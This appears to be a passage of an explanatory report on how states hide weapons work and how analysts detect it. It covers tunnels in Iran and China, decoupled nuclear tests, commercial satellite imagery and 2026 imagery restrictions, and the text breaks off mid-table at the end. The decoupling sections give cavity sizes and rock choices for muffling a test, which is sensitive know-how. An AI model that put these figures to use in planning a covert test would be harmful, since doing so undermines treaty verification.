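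North Korea had nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, enough time to remove equipment, as Iraq had done at several sites in 1991. It could not have removed the tunnels themselves, so their layout is stronger evidence than their emptiness. American analysts had correctly identified a big underground site but were wrong about its purpose, or at least about how far work toward that purpose had progressed. North Korea never gave a convincing explanation of what the site was for.

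### Fordow, 2009

On 25 September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant, called Fordow, four days earlier. American officials said Iran did so only after learning that others had found the site.

Iran told the agency that it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007. The agency's commercial satellite pictures showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Those pictures cast doubt on Iran's dates, but tunnels in a mountain could have served the army as easily as the nuclear programme. American officials said they had watched the site for several years and waited to speak until they were confident of its function. They have not publicly explained what convinced them.

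The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. President Obama cited its size and configuration as evidence that it was not for peaceful use, an argument that required knowing what was inside the mountain.

### Iran's tunnels after the strikes of June 2025

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped their heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow and on Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site. American cruise missiles hit Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into gas for centrifuges.

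Satellites recorded much of the damage. The Yeshiva World's *Five Months After the 12-Day War* (2025) summarises an analysis by the Institute for Science and International Security, which found that the underground hall at Natanz appeared badly damaged, with no sign of repairs. The strikes had destroyed the ventilation shafts at Fordow, which Iran had since filled in. The institute concluded that Iran did not appear able to enrich uranium in any significant quantity.

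It is much harder to establish what became of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that before the war Iran held 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, not far below weapons grade. Enrichment plants store uranium as solid uranium hexafluoride, and in that form the stockpile would weigh about 650 kilograms and occupy some 130 litres, less than a bathtub. For safety it is divided among many small cylinders, but these still take up very little room.

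The best public clue is an Airbus satellite picture from 9 June 2025, four days before the war, which shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). Israel National News' *IAEA chief* (2026) also reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in April 2026 that most of the material was probably still at Isfahan. He called this a best estimate because his inspectors had not been able to check the agency's seals.

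The blocked entrances made the estimate more reliable, since nobody could drive the containers out until the Iranians had dug through the rubble. But pictures from late September and early October 2025 showed heavy machinery clearing two of the three entrances, according to the Azerbaijani site Haqqin (2025). One truck had brought in 18 containers, so one or two trips between satellite passes might be enough to remove them. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed the material had not left the sites where Iran had stored it.

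Isfahan may also contain an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or condition, or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats suspected it was in the tunnels, where satellites had recorded vehicles coming and going. An Israeli blog, Intelli Times, claims that coordinates from Iran match one of the tunnel entrances, according to the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo (2026), but the IAEA has not confirmed this.

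Iran is also building in new places. Pickaxe Mountain, a deep granite site near Natanz, has been under construction since 2020, when Iran said it would assemble centrifuges there. According to Infobae's *El régimen de Irán avanza en la construcción de nuevas instalaciones nucleares* (2025), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, considered whether it could be an assembly plant, a site for metalworking that Iran used to do at Isfahan, or a secret enrichment plant.

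A year later, CSIS examined six years of pictures and found more construction in 2026 than ever before, according to Gulf News' *Satellite images show surge in construction at Iran's deeply buried Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). CSIS could not confirm an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges inside. It judged that the site was probably not yet enriching uranium, because it saw none of the activity expected around a working plant. That judgment is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, since Iran knows that analysts look for such activity and Tarmiya also lacked several of the expected signs.

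In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security reported another tunnel site, at Behjatabad, between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) describes the first signs of work in December 2025, a new road in January, and a second tunnel by June. The institute said that the site's function was unclear and that it could not rule out a nuclear purpose. An analyst could say that of almost any new tunnel in Iran, which has many similar sites. The pictures do show the speed of the work, which the institute found unusual.

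In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate. By November inspectors still had access to almost none of the declared sites except the Bushehr power station.

### China's tunnels and the number of its warheads

Analysts studying Iran are trying to find out what particular tunnels hold, while the debate about China has been over whether the total length of its tunnels reveals the size of its nuclear arsenal. In 2009 Chinese military media reported that the country's missile force had dug more than 5,000 kilometres of them. Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, studied the network with his students for several years. In 2011 they suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads, about ten times the usual estimate.

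Specialists at the Federation of American Scientists and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) rejected the figure. Gregory Kulacki of UCS traced the claim of thousands of warheads to unreliable internet posts from the 1990s. Independent estimates at the time put China's military plutonium stock at around two tonnes, enough for about 500 warheads at 4 kilograms each. An arsenal of 3,000 would need 12 tonnes.

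Long tunnels also make sense for a small arsenal. If China had 100 mobile launchers and each could be behind any of 1,000 entrances, an attacker would have to block all 1,000 to be sure of stopping them. A country with few missiles has more reason to pay for such protection than one with thousands. Still, China's secrecy left room to overestimate or underestimate its arsenal, and the Pentagon's estimate has since risen above 600 warheads. Analysts could follow much of that growth above ground, including in new missile silo fields.

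### How a cavity muffles an explosion

Tunnels can also hide a nuclear test, at least in part. When rock closely surrounds a nuclear device, the explosion vaporises and crushes the nearest rock and pushes the rest outward, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large air-filled cavity, the explosion heats the air and the pressure spreads over the whole wall. If the wall can bear the pressure without breaking, the rock flexes slightly and sends out much weaker waves, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

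The pressure in the cavity, once the gas has filled it, is roughly

P = (γ − 1)E / V,

where E is the energy of the explosion, V the volume of the cavity, and γ a property of the gas, about 1.2 for very hot air. One kiloton is 4.2 × 10¹² joules. In a sphere with a radius of 25 metres, which holds about 65,000 cubic metres, it produces a pressure of 13 megapascals, or almost 130 atmospheres. At a depth of 800 metres the weight of the overlying salt already presses on the cavity with about 18 megapascals, so the gas does not overcome the force that holds the rock together.

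The strength of the seismic waves at low frequencies depends on how much extra volume the cavity gains as its wall moves outward. For a sphere in elastic rock of stiffness μ, that is

ΔV = 3PV / 4μ = 3(γ − 1)E / 4μ.

The second expression does not contain V, so once a cavity is large enough to keep the rock from breaking, making it larger does not muffle low-frequency waves any further.

Because the pressure depends on the energy per cubic metre, the cavity radius needed to muffle a test grows with the cube root of the explosive yield. *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing* (Leith, 2001), a US Geological Survey report, uses a radius of 25 metres for one kiloton in salt and 20 metres in granite, at a depth of 828 metres. The other figures in the table follow from these two radii and the same 50 per cent swelling as in the tunnel example.

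| Yield | Radius in salt | Radius in granite | Granite to remove | Granite after swelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kilotons | 12 m | 9 m | 3,400 m³ | 5,000 m³ |
| 1 kiloton | 25 m | 20 m | 33,500 m³ | 50,000 m³ |
| 10 kilotons | 54 m | 43 m | 335,000 m³ | 500,000 m³ |

A cavity that is much too small to muffle a nuclear test can instead strengthen its seismic signal. *Enhanced Coupling and Decoupling of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a set of computer calculations for granite, found that a one-kiloton explosion produced the strongest signal in a cavity about 2 metres in radius, stronger than if the device were packed in solid rock.

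### The Sterling experiment

The United States tested the idea in a salt dome in Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 it fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device packed tightly in the salt at a depth of about 830 metres. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. On 3 December 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. Leith's rule gives a radius of 18 metres for full decoupling at that yield, so the cavity was almost large enough.

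Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt, the strongest decoupling on record. The original analysis also found that the frequencies of the waves did not match theory. *Sterling revisited*, a later study from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, attributed the mismatch to a failure to account properly for noise, and found near-perfect agreement with theory after correcting for it.

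The factor of 70 applies to low frequencies. *Experimental spectral analysis of SALMON/STERLING decoupling* examined recordings from a station 27 kilometres away. At 25 vibrations a second, Salmon's surface waves were about 100 times stronger than Sterling's, but its compressional waves were only 17 times stronger, little more than the 14-fold difference in yield. Stations close to a test can record these faster vibrations before the ground absorbs them, so they have a better chance of detecting a muffled explosion.

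The Soviet Union ran a similar pair of tests in a salt dome at Azgir, Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* (1993) dates them to December 1971 and March 1976.

### What a cheat would have to build

Salt is the easier material. Engineers can dissolve a cavern by pumping in water, so they leave no heap of rock, but they have to dispose of the brine. Oil and gas companies have made thousands of such caverns for storage, and Leith points out that a state could empty an existing one without any visible sign. If a satellite photographed the drilling rigs, the owner could describe them as part of the oil industry.

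Digging in hard rock produces spoil and requires more skill. Leith considered building a cavity for one kiloton a modest challenge, but thought that secretly building a compact one for ten kilotons would be a "landmark achievement". Long chambers are easier to build than spheres because the strength of a roof depends mainly on its narrowest span. Leith thought they would work almost as well as spheres, partly because of Soviet tests with chemical explosives in limestone. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, cites the same tests for a muffling factor of only 5 to 10 in tunnel-like chambers. With that factor, a state would have to test at a much lower yield to stay hidden.

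A state hiding a nuclear test also has to keep radioactive gas underground. At Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, 28 of 42 underground tests leaked gas. Leith thought that a small test, if deep enough, would probably not release enough for the international network to identify, and that a state could test its cavity with chemical explosives first. Kitov is more sceptical about hard rock, where gas can escape through cracks, and considers thick salt the only reliable container.

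### The dispute over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China and the United States have both signed but not ratified the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Liang (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for America to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing.

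Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, more than 700 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's declared tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 measured 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian university group, so even the smallest shook the ground about 140 times harder than the 2.75 event.

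A rule of thumb for explosions in hard rock relates magnitude M to the yield W in kilotons and the decoupling factor D:

M = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ W − log₁₀ D.

For one kiloton and a decoupling factor of 70, the rule gives a magnitude of 2.6, the same as Leith's figure. A magnitude of 2.75 without decoupling corresponds to about 5 tonnes of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 report in which the US National Academies expected factors of 20 to 40 in rock, which would raise the yield to between 300 and 750 tonnes. The American claim is therefore physically possible, but the calculation is not evidence for it, because a small earthquake of the same magnitude would give the same answer. The rule also comes from much larger explosions and may be quite inaccurate for one this small.

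The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, detected two very small events 12 seconds apart near Lop Nur at that time. Both were far below its threshold for identifying a nuclear explosion, about 500 tonnes (CTBTO, 2026), so it could not determine their cause with confidence. The published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a single explosion, although locations from such weak signals can be far off.

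NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal at 9:18. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which an explosion could explain. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute a test.

Kitov reprocessed three days of the network's data with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble earlier events in the same area. He found 30 small events in a region slightly larger than France, where the official catalogue listed only one. Most occurred at hours that suggested mining and other industrial blasting. If such events were spread evenly across the region, one would occur within 60 kilometres of the test site about every five days. They cluster around known mining and earthquake areas, so a small event near the test site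 is rarer than that, but not very unusual. Analysts have not yet reviewed his automatic detections, and he does not identify any of them as the alleged test.

Satellite images did not settle the matter either. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez, CSIS, 2026) compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change, but it used only two images of one part of a large site. It also describes Lop Nur as geologically suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock, where decoupling works less well.

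Seismologists can identify the source of larger events more reliably. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near the site resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Comparison with old tests might also let the network detect new explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites such as Lop Nur, according to a 2020 report that Liang cites. But all the known tests there were far larger than the alleged one, and the public record contains no decoupled explosion at Lop Nur for comparison.

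On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives with radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Better models of such explosions may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 recordings, but inspectors at Lop Nur could look for a cavity and radioactive traces. The treaty provides for such inspections only once it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications, including those of China and the United States.

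## Commercial satellites and open-source analysts, 1999 to 2026

CSIS studied the Chinese test tunnels and Iran's new mountain site with pictures that anyone can buy. During the Cold War only a few governments had satellite pictures of this quality, so a state with something to hide could concentrate on hiding it from its rivals' satellites. In September 1999 an American company, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite able to record details one metre across. Open-source analysts, the journalists, academics and hobbyists who work from public sources, could then buy pictures good enough to examine a factory or an airfield.

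### From one satellite to several hundred

Companies have since taken more detailed pictures and taken them more often, though seldom with the same satellite. In 2014 the American firm DigitalGlobe, now called Vantor, launched a satellite that recorded details of 31 centimetres. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, instead built many shoebox-sized satellites, and in 2017 it began photographing almost all of the Earth's land every day. Its pictures show details of three to five metres, enough to reveal a new building or a large pit but not to identify a truck.

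Commercial radar has improved too. The Finnish company ICEYE launched its first small radar satellite in 2018, and American firms followed. Several of these companies now sell images with a resolution of about 25 centimetres. Commercial thermal imaging has developed more slowly. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in June 2023 that took thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but it failed after six months.

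| Operator | Sensor | Finest detail, roughly | Coverage the operator claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet (daily satellites) | Optical | 3–5 m | Almost all land once a day |
| Vantor | Optical | 30 cm | Some places up to 15 times a day |
| Chang Guang, China (Jilin-1) | Optical | 50 cm | Any place up to 40 times a day |
| ICEYE | Radar | 25 cm | Many places several times a day |
| European Union (Sentinel-2) | Optical | 10 m | All land every five days |

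The figure of 40 visits comes from Chinese state media, which The Wall Street Journal cited in an article republished by To Vima. Chang Guang has more than 150 satellites, plans 300, and says it will eventually be able to photograph any location within ten minutes. The European images have much lower resolution but are free.

### What 15 passes a day would leave

The crew in the concealment-window example had 15 working hours a day with six evenly spaced passes. With 15 passes, it would have an hour and a half, split into six-minute periods too short to build anything. Chang Guang's 40 passes would come 36 minutes apart, and the crew needs an hour just to cover the site.

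A crew that works under a permanent roof loses no time to covering and uncovering its work, however many satellites pass. Frequent coverage therefore makes it harder to time work around satellites but does much less against permanent covers. The weakness of these covers is that analysts can see them.

Actual coverage is also much thinner than the claims suggest. A satellite that can see a site may be photographing something else. A camera like the one on Vantor's 2014 satellite records a strip about 13 kilometres wide when it points straight down. If the satellite circles the Earth 15 times a day, it needs about 40,000 / (15 × 13), or 205 days, to photograph the whole equator once. Operators therefore point their sharpest cameras where customers ask, and few customers request images of remote deserts.

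Passes are also unevenly spaced, since Planet's daily satellites cross most places in the morning. Cloud hides more than half of the Earth's land at any moment. A crew cannot know which passes will produce a picture, so it must cover up for all of them to be certain of staying hidden. If it accepts some risk, it can keep working during most passes. Even if a satellite photographs the work, it may stay secret until someone looks at the picture. But companies archive their images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious later can look back through years of them.

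### The silo fields in the Chinese desert

At the end of June 2021, The Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, had found 119 nearly identical building sites in the desert near Yumen, in north-western China. He and his colleague Jeffrey Lewis concluded that they were silos for intercontinental missiles. The sites were about three kilometres apart in a regular grid. Crews were digging round pits at some sites and had put up inflatable domes over others. The sites resembled about a dozen silos that China had already built at a missile training area in Inner Mongolia, so analysts knew what to look for.

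Planet's satellites had photographed the area repeatedly, and archived images showed that work had begun around March 2020, so the field had gone unreported for about 15 months. On 26 July 2021 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, less than five months after work started. In August Roderick Lee, of a US Air Force research institute, identified a third in Inner Mongolia, where construction had begun in April or May. The three fields have about 320 silos between them. The later discoveries were probably quicker because analysts knew the pattern and were looking for it.

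American intelligence may have known about the fields much earlier. After the Hami report, US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear forces, commented that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The 15 months therefore measure only how long the fields escaped public notice.

The domes prevented satellites from photographing the holes during the most sensitive work. They may also have kept out sand and weather, the reason the United States gave for its own silo shelters in the 1970s. But identical domes at regular intervals in an empty desert are easy to see even in Planet's coarse pictures, so analysts knew where to aim sharper cameras. A single dome might have been mistaken for something else. Some Chinese commentators suggested that the sites were for wind turbines, but turbines need neither domes nor the buried cables that linked the holes to what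 looked like launch control centres.

The pictures could not show how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis suggested that China might move a smaller number of missiles among them, so that an attacker would have to target every silo. In December 2025, four and a half years after the public learned where the silos were, the Pentagon estimated that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them, about a third of the total.

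### Russian troops around Ukraine

In November 2021 Vantor, then called Maxar, released pictures of Russian armour massing near Yelnya, in western Russia. Over the next three months its satellites photographed new camps in Crimea and Belarus and along Ukraine's borders. Russia hardly tried to hide the troops and said they were on exercises. On 15 February 2022 it announced that some were returning to base.

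Governments disagreed much more about the purpose of the Russian troops than about their number. The United States and Britain, which said they had intelligence about Russian plans as well as pictures, warned of an invasion. Ukraine's president publicly played down the danger. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia so much that it would choose another option. The pictures were better evidence of Russia's capabilities than of its president's intentions, though field hospitals and a pontoon bridge near the Ukrainian border did make it less likely that the troops were there only for an exercise.

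They were more useful for predicting when the attack would begin. On 23 February a commercial radar satellite recorded a column of Russian vehicles beside a road near Belgorod. At about 3.15 the next morning, Lewis and his colleagues noticed that Google Maps showed a traffic jam at the same place. The data probably came from the phones of civilian drivers whom the column had held up. President Putin announced the invasion more than two hours later. Google soon switched off live traffic information for Ukraine.

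### False tracks at sea and in the air

Open-source analysts also track ships and aircraft using radio broadcasts that report their positions to help avoid collisions. A crew can switch off its transmitter or enter a false identity. The broadcasts have little protection against forgery, so anyone with the right equipment can create a false track.

In June 2021 the public ship-tracking system showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving the Ukrainian port of Odesa at night and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams in Odesa showed both ships still at their moorings, so no satellite was needed to check the tracks. Nobody has publicly established who forged them. They might have been useful to anyone who wanted to accuse the ships of a provocation.

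Satellites can also expose ships that hide their position. Ships smuggling stolen grain often conceal or falsify their location, and the open-source group Bellingcat used Planet's frequent satellite images to follow them, according to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026).

A state can also mislead open-source analysts with real movements. Before American bombers struck Iran in June 2025, the Air Force sent other B-2s west over the Pacific as a decoy while the strike force flew east. Enthusiasts tracked the western group and spread the news, which helped the deception.

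### Chinese firms and American forces in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before and during the campaign, Chinese companies published what they said were the positions of American forces. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post report carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes how MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, used AI to count aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar and to follow two American aircraft carriers. According to Aris (2026), in *China’s high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance*, the magazine Aviation Week confirmed what one annotated picture showed: more than a dozen American planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia.

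Other claims are much weaker. Jing'an Technology, also from Hangzhou, released what it called a recording of communications between two B-2 bombers, then deleted it. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft. The Wall Street Journal could not verify MizarVision's claims to have tracked bombers and carriers.

The source of MizarVision's images is disputed. Some appeared to come from Vantor and the European company Airbus. Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities, Planet said it had checked and the images were not its own, and Airbus said a congressman's letter accusing it contained "many inaccuracies". A person in China's private defence industry told The Washington Post that MizarVision analysed publicly available Western images but had no real-time access to American satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute,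 a think tank, thought it also bought many images from China's Jilin-1 satellites.

Officials in Washington differed on how dangerous this was. The House Select Committee on China, whose members want tighter controls on Chinese technology companies, called the threat "imminent". An official who tracks foreign technology said the firms might not yet have the capability and that their intent was the bigger worry. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that adversaries were supplying information to Iran but said American forces responded by moving things around. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that the firms were partly trying to make up for China's embarrassing failure to foresee the American operation that captured Venezuela's president in January.

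The threat depended on how old the pictures were. Haun's six-hour limit for useful intelligence in Kosovo applies to carriers and bombers as much as to tanks, and social media posts rarely meet it. Parked aircraft and fixed radars are easier targets, but Iran did not need social media to find them. According to UA.News' *Nvidia chips used to train AI for satellite purchased by Iran*, which draws on Iranian military documents obtained by the Financial Times, Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese satellite already in orbit in September 2024. In March 2026 the satellite photographed American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan before and after Iranian strikes. The strike in Saudi Arabia damaged five American tanker aircraft. MizarVision's posts probably helped its own reputation more than Iran's targeting.

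On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on three Chinese satellite firms. Kasapoglu, of the Hudson Institute think tank, reports that the department accused MizarVision of publishing images of American activity, Earth Eye of supplying images directly to Tehran, and Chang Guang of collecting and supplying images. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* called the measures vague and unlikely to have any effect. MizarVision boasted of the sanctions in a recruitment campaign, according to The Star's *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* (2026).

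### How governments restrict pictures

The US government has more power over American companies. Since 1992 each has needed a licence that lets the government order it to withhold pictures for national security, a power known as shutter control. Lenfestey and colleagues explain that licence conditions can also limit how sharp images are, which places are photographed, or how soon customers receive the pictures. A 1996 law barred American firms from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those commonly available from foreign companies. In practice the limit was two metres until 2020, when regulators lowered it to 40 centimetres because foreign firms were selling sharper images.

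The US government has never formally used shutter control. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite able to photograph Afghanistan in detail. Companies have also limited sales themselves. After the Gaza war began in 2023, Planet and Maxar restricted or delayed images of the area. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed firms to limit pictures of its territory.

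Delaying the release of images is popular because they are hard to control afterward. Lenfestey and colleagues write that once a company archives an image, it is nearly impossible to keep it from hostile buyers. American law generally exempts "information and informational materials" from sanctions, and officials have read this to include archived satellite images.

### Which limits applied in 2026

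Planet imposed the most important limits during the Iran war, in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | Pictures affected | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, but not Iran | Four-day delay |
| 9–11 March | All of Iran and nearby allied bases as well | Fourteen-day delay |
| 4 April | Iran and the wider conflict zone, back to about 9 March | Withheld indefinitely, with case-by-case releases |
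| Early July | Nearly 800 Iranian sites | Withheld pictures released |
| 13 July | Part of the Gulf of Oman, from the EU's Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites | 24-hour delay |
| November | Wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon | Access restricted |

Planet's first delay did not cover Iran, according to an AFP report on Space War. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* dates Planet's note to customers extending the delay to 9 March, while CJR dates it to 11 March. At that stage Planet and Vantor said that no government had ordered them to act, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

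In April Planet told customers that the American government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold pictures, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Vantor told CJR that it had received no explicit request and was following its long-standing policy of restricting images of places where American and allied forces are operating. Both statements could be true if officials asked some firms formally and relied on the others' existing rules.

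Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* puts the July release at about 250,000 pictures, taken from 9 March onward. Restrictions stayed in force for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), which summarises a BBC report.

American forces resumed their attacks on Iran on 7 July. Six days later the European Union agreed to an American request, made in May, to delay the release of its free satellite images. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes the delay as covering the Gulf, but the decision by the Council of the EU (2026) covers only a defined part of the Gulf of Oman. The EU may also have delayed images of other areas. Libnanews' *Images satellites : l’UE confirme des restrictions* (2026) reported in November that the EU had confirmed restrictions, after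 an investigation found a 24-hour lag in images of Gaza and the West Bank. In 2025, Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* had found similar gaps in Sentinel-2's coverage of that sea, while Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships.

By November, Planet was again restricting access at the American government's request. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that lists monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work hampered, which suggests that the limits again covered at least part of Iran. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to draft a new plan for regulating satellite companies with government contracts.

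### Who lost access

Officials justified the limits by saying that Iran could use commercial pictures to find American troops. Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve that problem and that an indefinite hold probably had more to do with embarrassing images. He is right about aircraft and troops, which will have moved within two weeks. An old picture of a damaged radar could still show Iran whether to attack it again, so the longer hold had some military value. That value was small if Iran could take its own pictures of the radar, and CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company.

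The limits hindered efforts to check the American government's claims about the war. On its first day, a missile killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and President Trump denied American responsibility. Journalists used satellite pictures and video to conclude that an American missile had probably hit the school, and a US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026). Planet's first delay began six days after the strike, and the journalists would have needed longer to make their case if it had already been in force.

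The Washington Post assessed Iran's strikes on American bases using images that Iran had released, which it checked against older Planet pictures and coarser European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 sites, far more than the U.S. government had acknowledged. The Iranian pictures appeared genuine, but Iran chose which to publish, and the reporters found ten damaged structures that were missing from them. A state can mislead people by releasing only the authentic pictures that suit it, and outsiders can detect this only if they have another source.

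Open-source analysts often get their satellite images from American companies. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher quoted in Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026), said such companies were very sensitive to pressure from Washington because the American government was their main customer. Foreign sellers benefit from this. A Dubai distributor of Chinese images advertises "no export license delays". But Chinese companies answer to the Chinese government, so analysts may find it harder to buy images of Chinese sites from them than images of American ones.

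## How quickly watched states learn, and what watchers can do

Open-source analysts usually publish their methods along with their findings, so the states they study can learn which signs gave them away. Intelligence agencies keep their methods secret, but watched states have learned similar lessons from spies, diplomatic protests and air raids. Once a state knows about a method, how long the method stays useful depends mostly on what the state has to change to escape it.

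### Five reactions compared

| Watched state | What it learned | How it learned | What it changed | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1978 | The KH-11 satellite took photographs | Bought the manual from a former CIA employee | Moved or hid mobile weapons during passes | At most five and a half months |
| Soviet Union, 1975–77 | American satellites intercepted missile telemetry | Bought documents from a contractor's clerk | Encoded the telemetry | About six months after the last sale, over two years after the first |
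| India, 1995–98 | American analysts were watching activity at Pokhran in detail | A diplomatic protest and a newspaper story | Worked at night, buried cables, put equipment under cover | At most 29 months, perhaps under five |
| Iraq, from 1981 | Israel would bomb a known reactor | The raid on Osirak | Built secret plants with a different technology | Three months to decide, most of a decade to build |
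| Yugoslavia, 1999 | NATO took hours to strike what it had photographed | Came under attack | Swapped real vehicles for dummies | At most 78 days, the length of the bombing |

The quickest changes were simple ones, such as covering equipment or stopping work when a satellite was due. The Americans did the same. According to a book Wilson cites, the crew of the *Glomar Explorer*, the ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, lowered a cable only once Soviet satellites had passed out of range. These changes took months at most, and perhaps only weeks. Encoding telemetry took somewhat longer because engineers had to alter the equipment on the missiles.

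Iraq had to rebuild, and almost ten years after the raid its first full-scale enrichment plant was only partly running. A state cannot move or hide some things, such as missile silos, at a reasonable cost.

Knowledge of a collection system also has to reach the troops responsible for camouflage. By October 1962 the Soviet Union had known about the U-2 for years, yet its troops in Cuba left their missiles uncovered.

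### Why the figures are rough

The table would miss a state that learned how it was observed and hid everything within a week, because nobody outside would know. Real reaction times may therefore be shorter than those listed. The record also contains few states that learned how they were observed and did nothing, because inaction is seldom reported, and including more of them would raise the average reaction time. Five famous cases cannot show which bias is larger. Most of the evidence comes from the watchers' side, and the claim that Yugoslav troops exploited a 12-hour delay has no stated source.

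Exactly when the watched state learned is uncertain even in the best-documented case. The Soviets had the whole KH-11 manual on 2 March 1978, but they still had to decide whether to believe it. A 1980 article in the U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings raised the possibility that the manual was an American plant, and said the Soviets could probably check with their large optical and electronic tracking stations. It also said that nobody outside the two intelligence communities could judge whether Moscow had misread the satellite. Kampiles's testimony is little help in fixing the date, because he said he had met his Soviet contact four times but also denied stealing the manual (Zimmer 1978, *Accused Spy Denies Stealing Secrets*).

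The Soviets took at most five and a half months to check the manual and act on it. If checking took two months, they needed at most three and a half months to act, and possibly much less.

### Inspection games

A watched state adapts to what it expects the watcher to do, so a watcher with a fixed routine is easy to evade. Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control studies in the 1960s and describes later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

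In a simple model, a state chooses whether to obey a treaty and an inspector chooses whether to visit. The inspector loses 1 by visiting. If the state cheats and isn't caught, the inspector loses 10 and the state gains 4. If the inspector catches the state cheating, the inspector loses 2 on top of the 1 for the visit, and the state loses 6.

| | State complies | State cheats |
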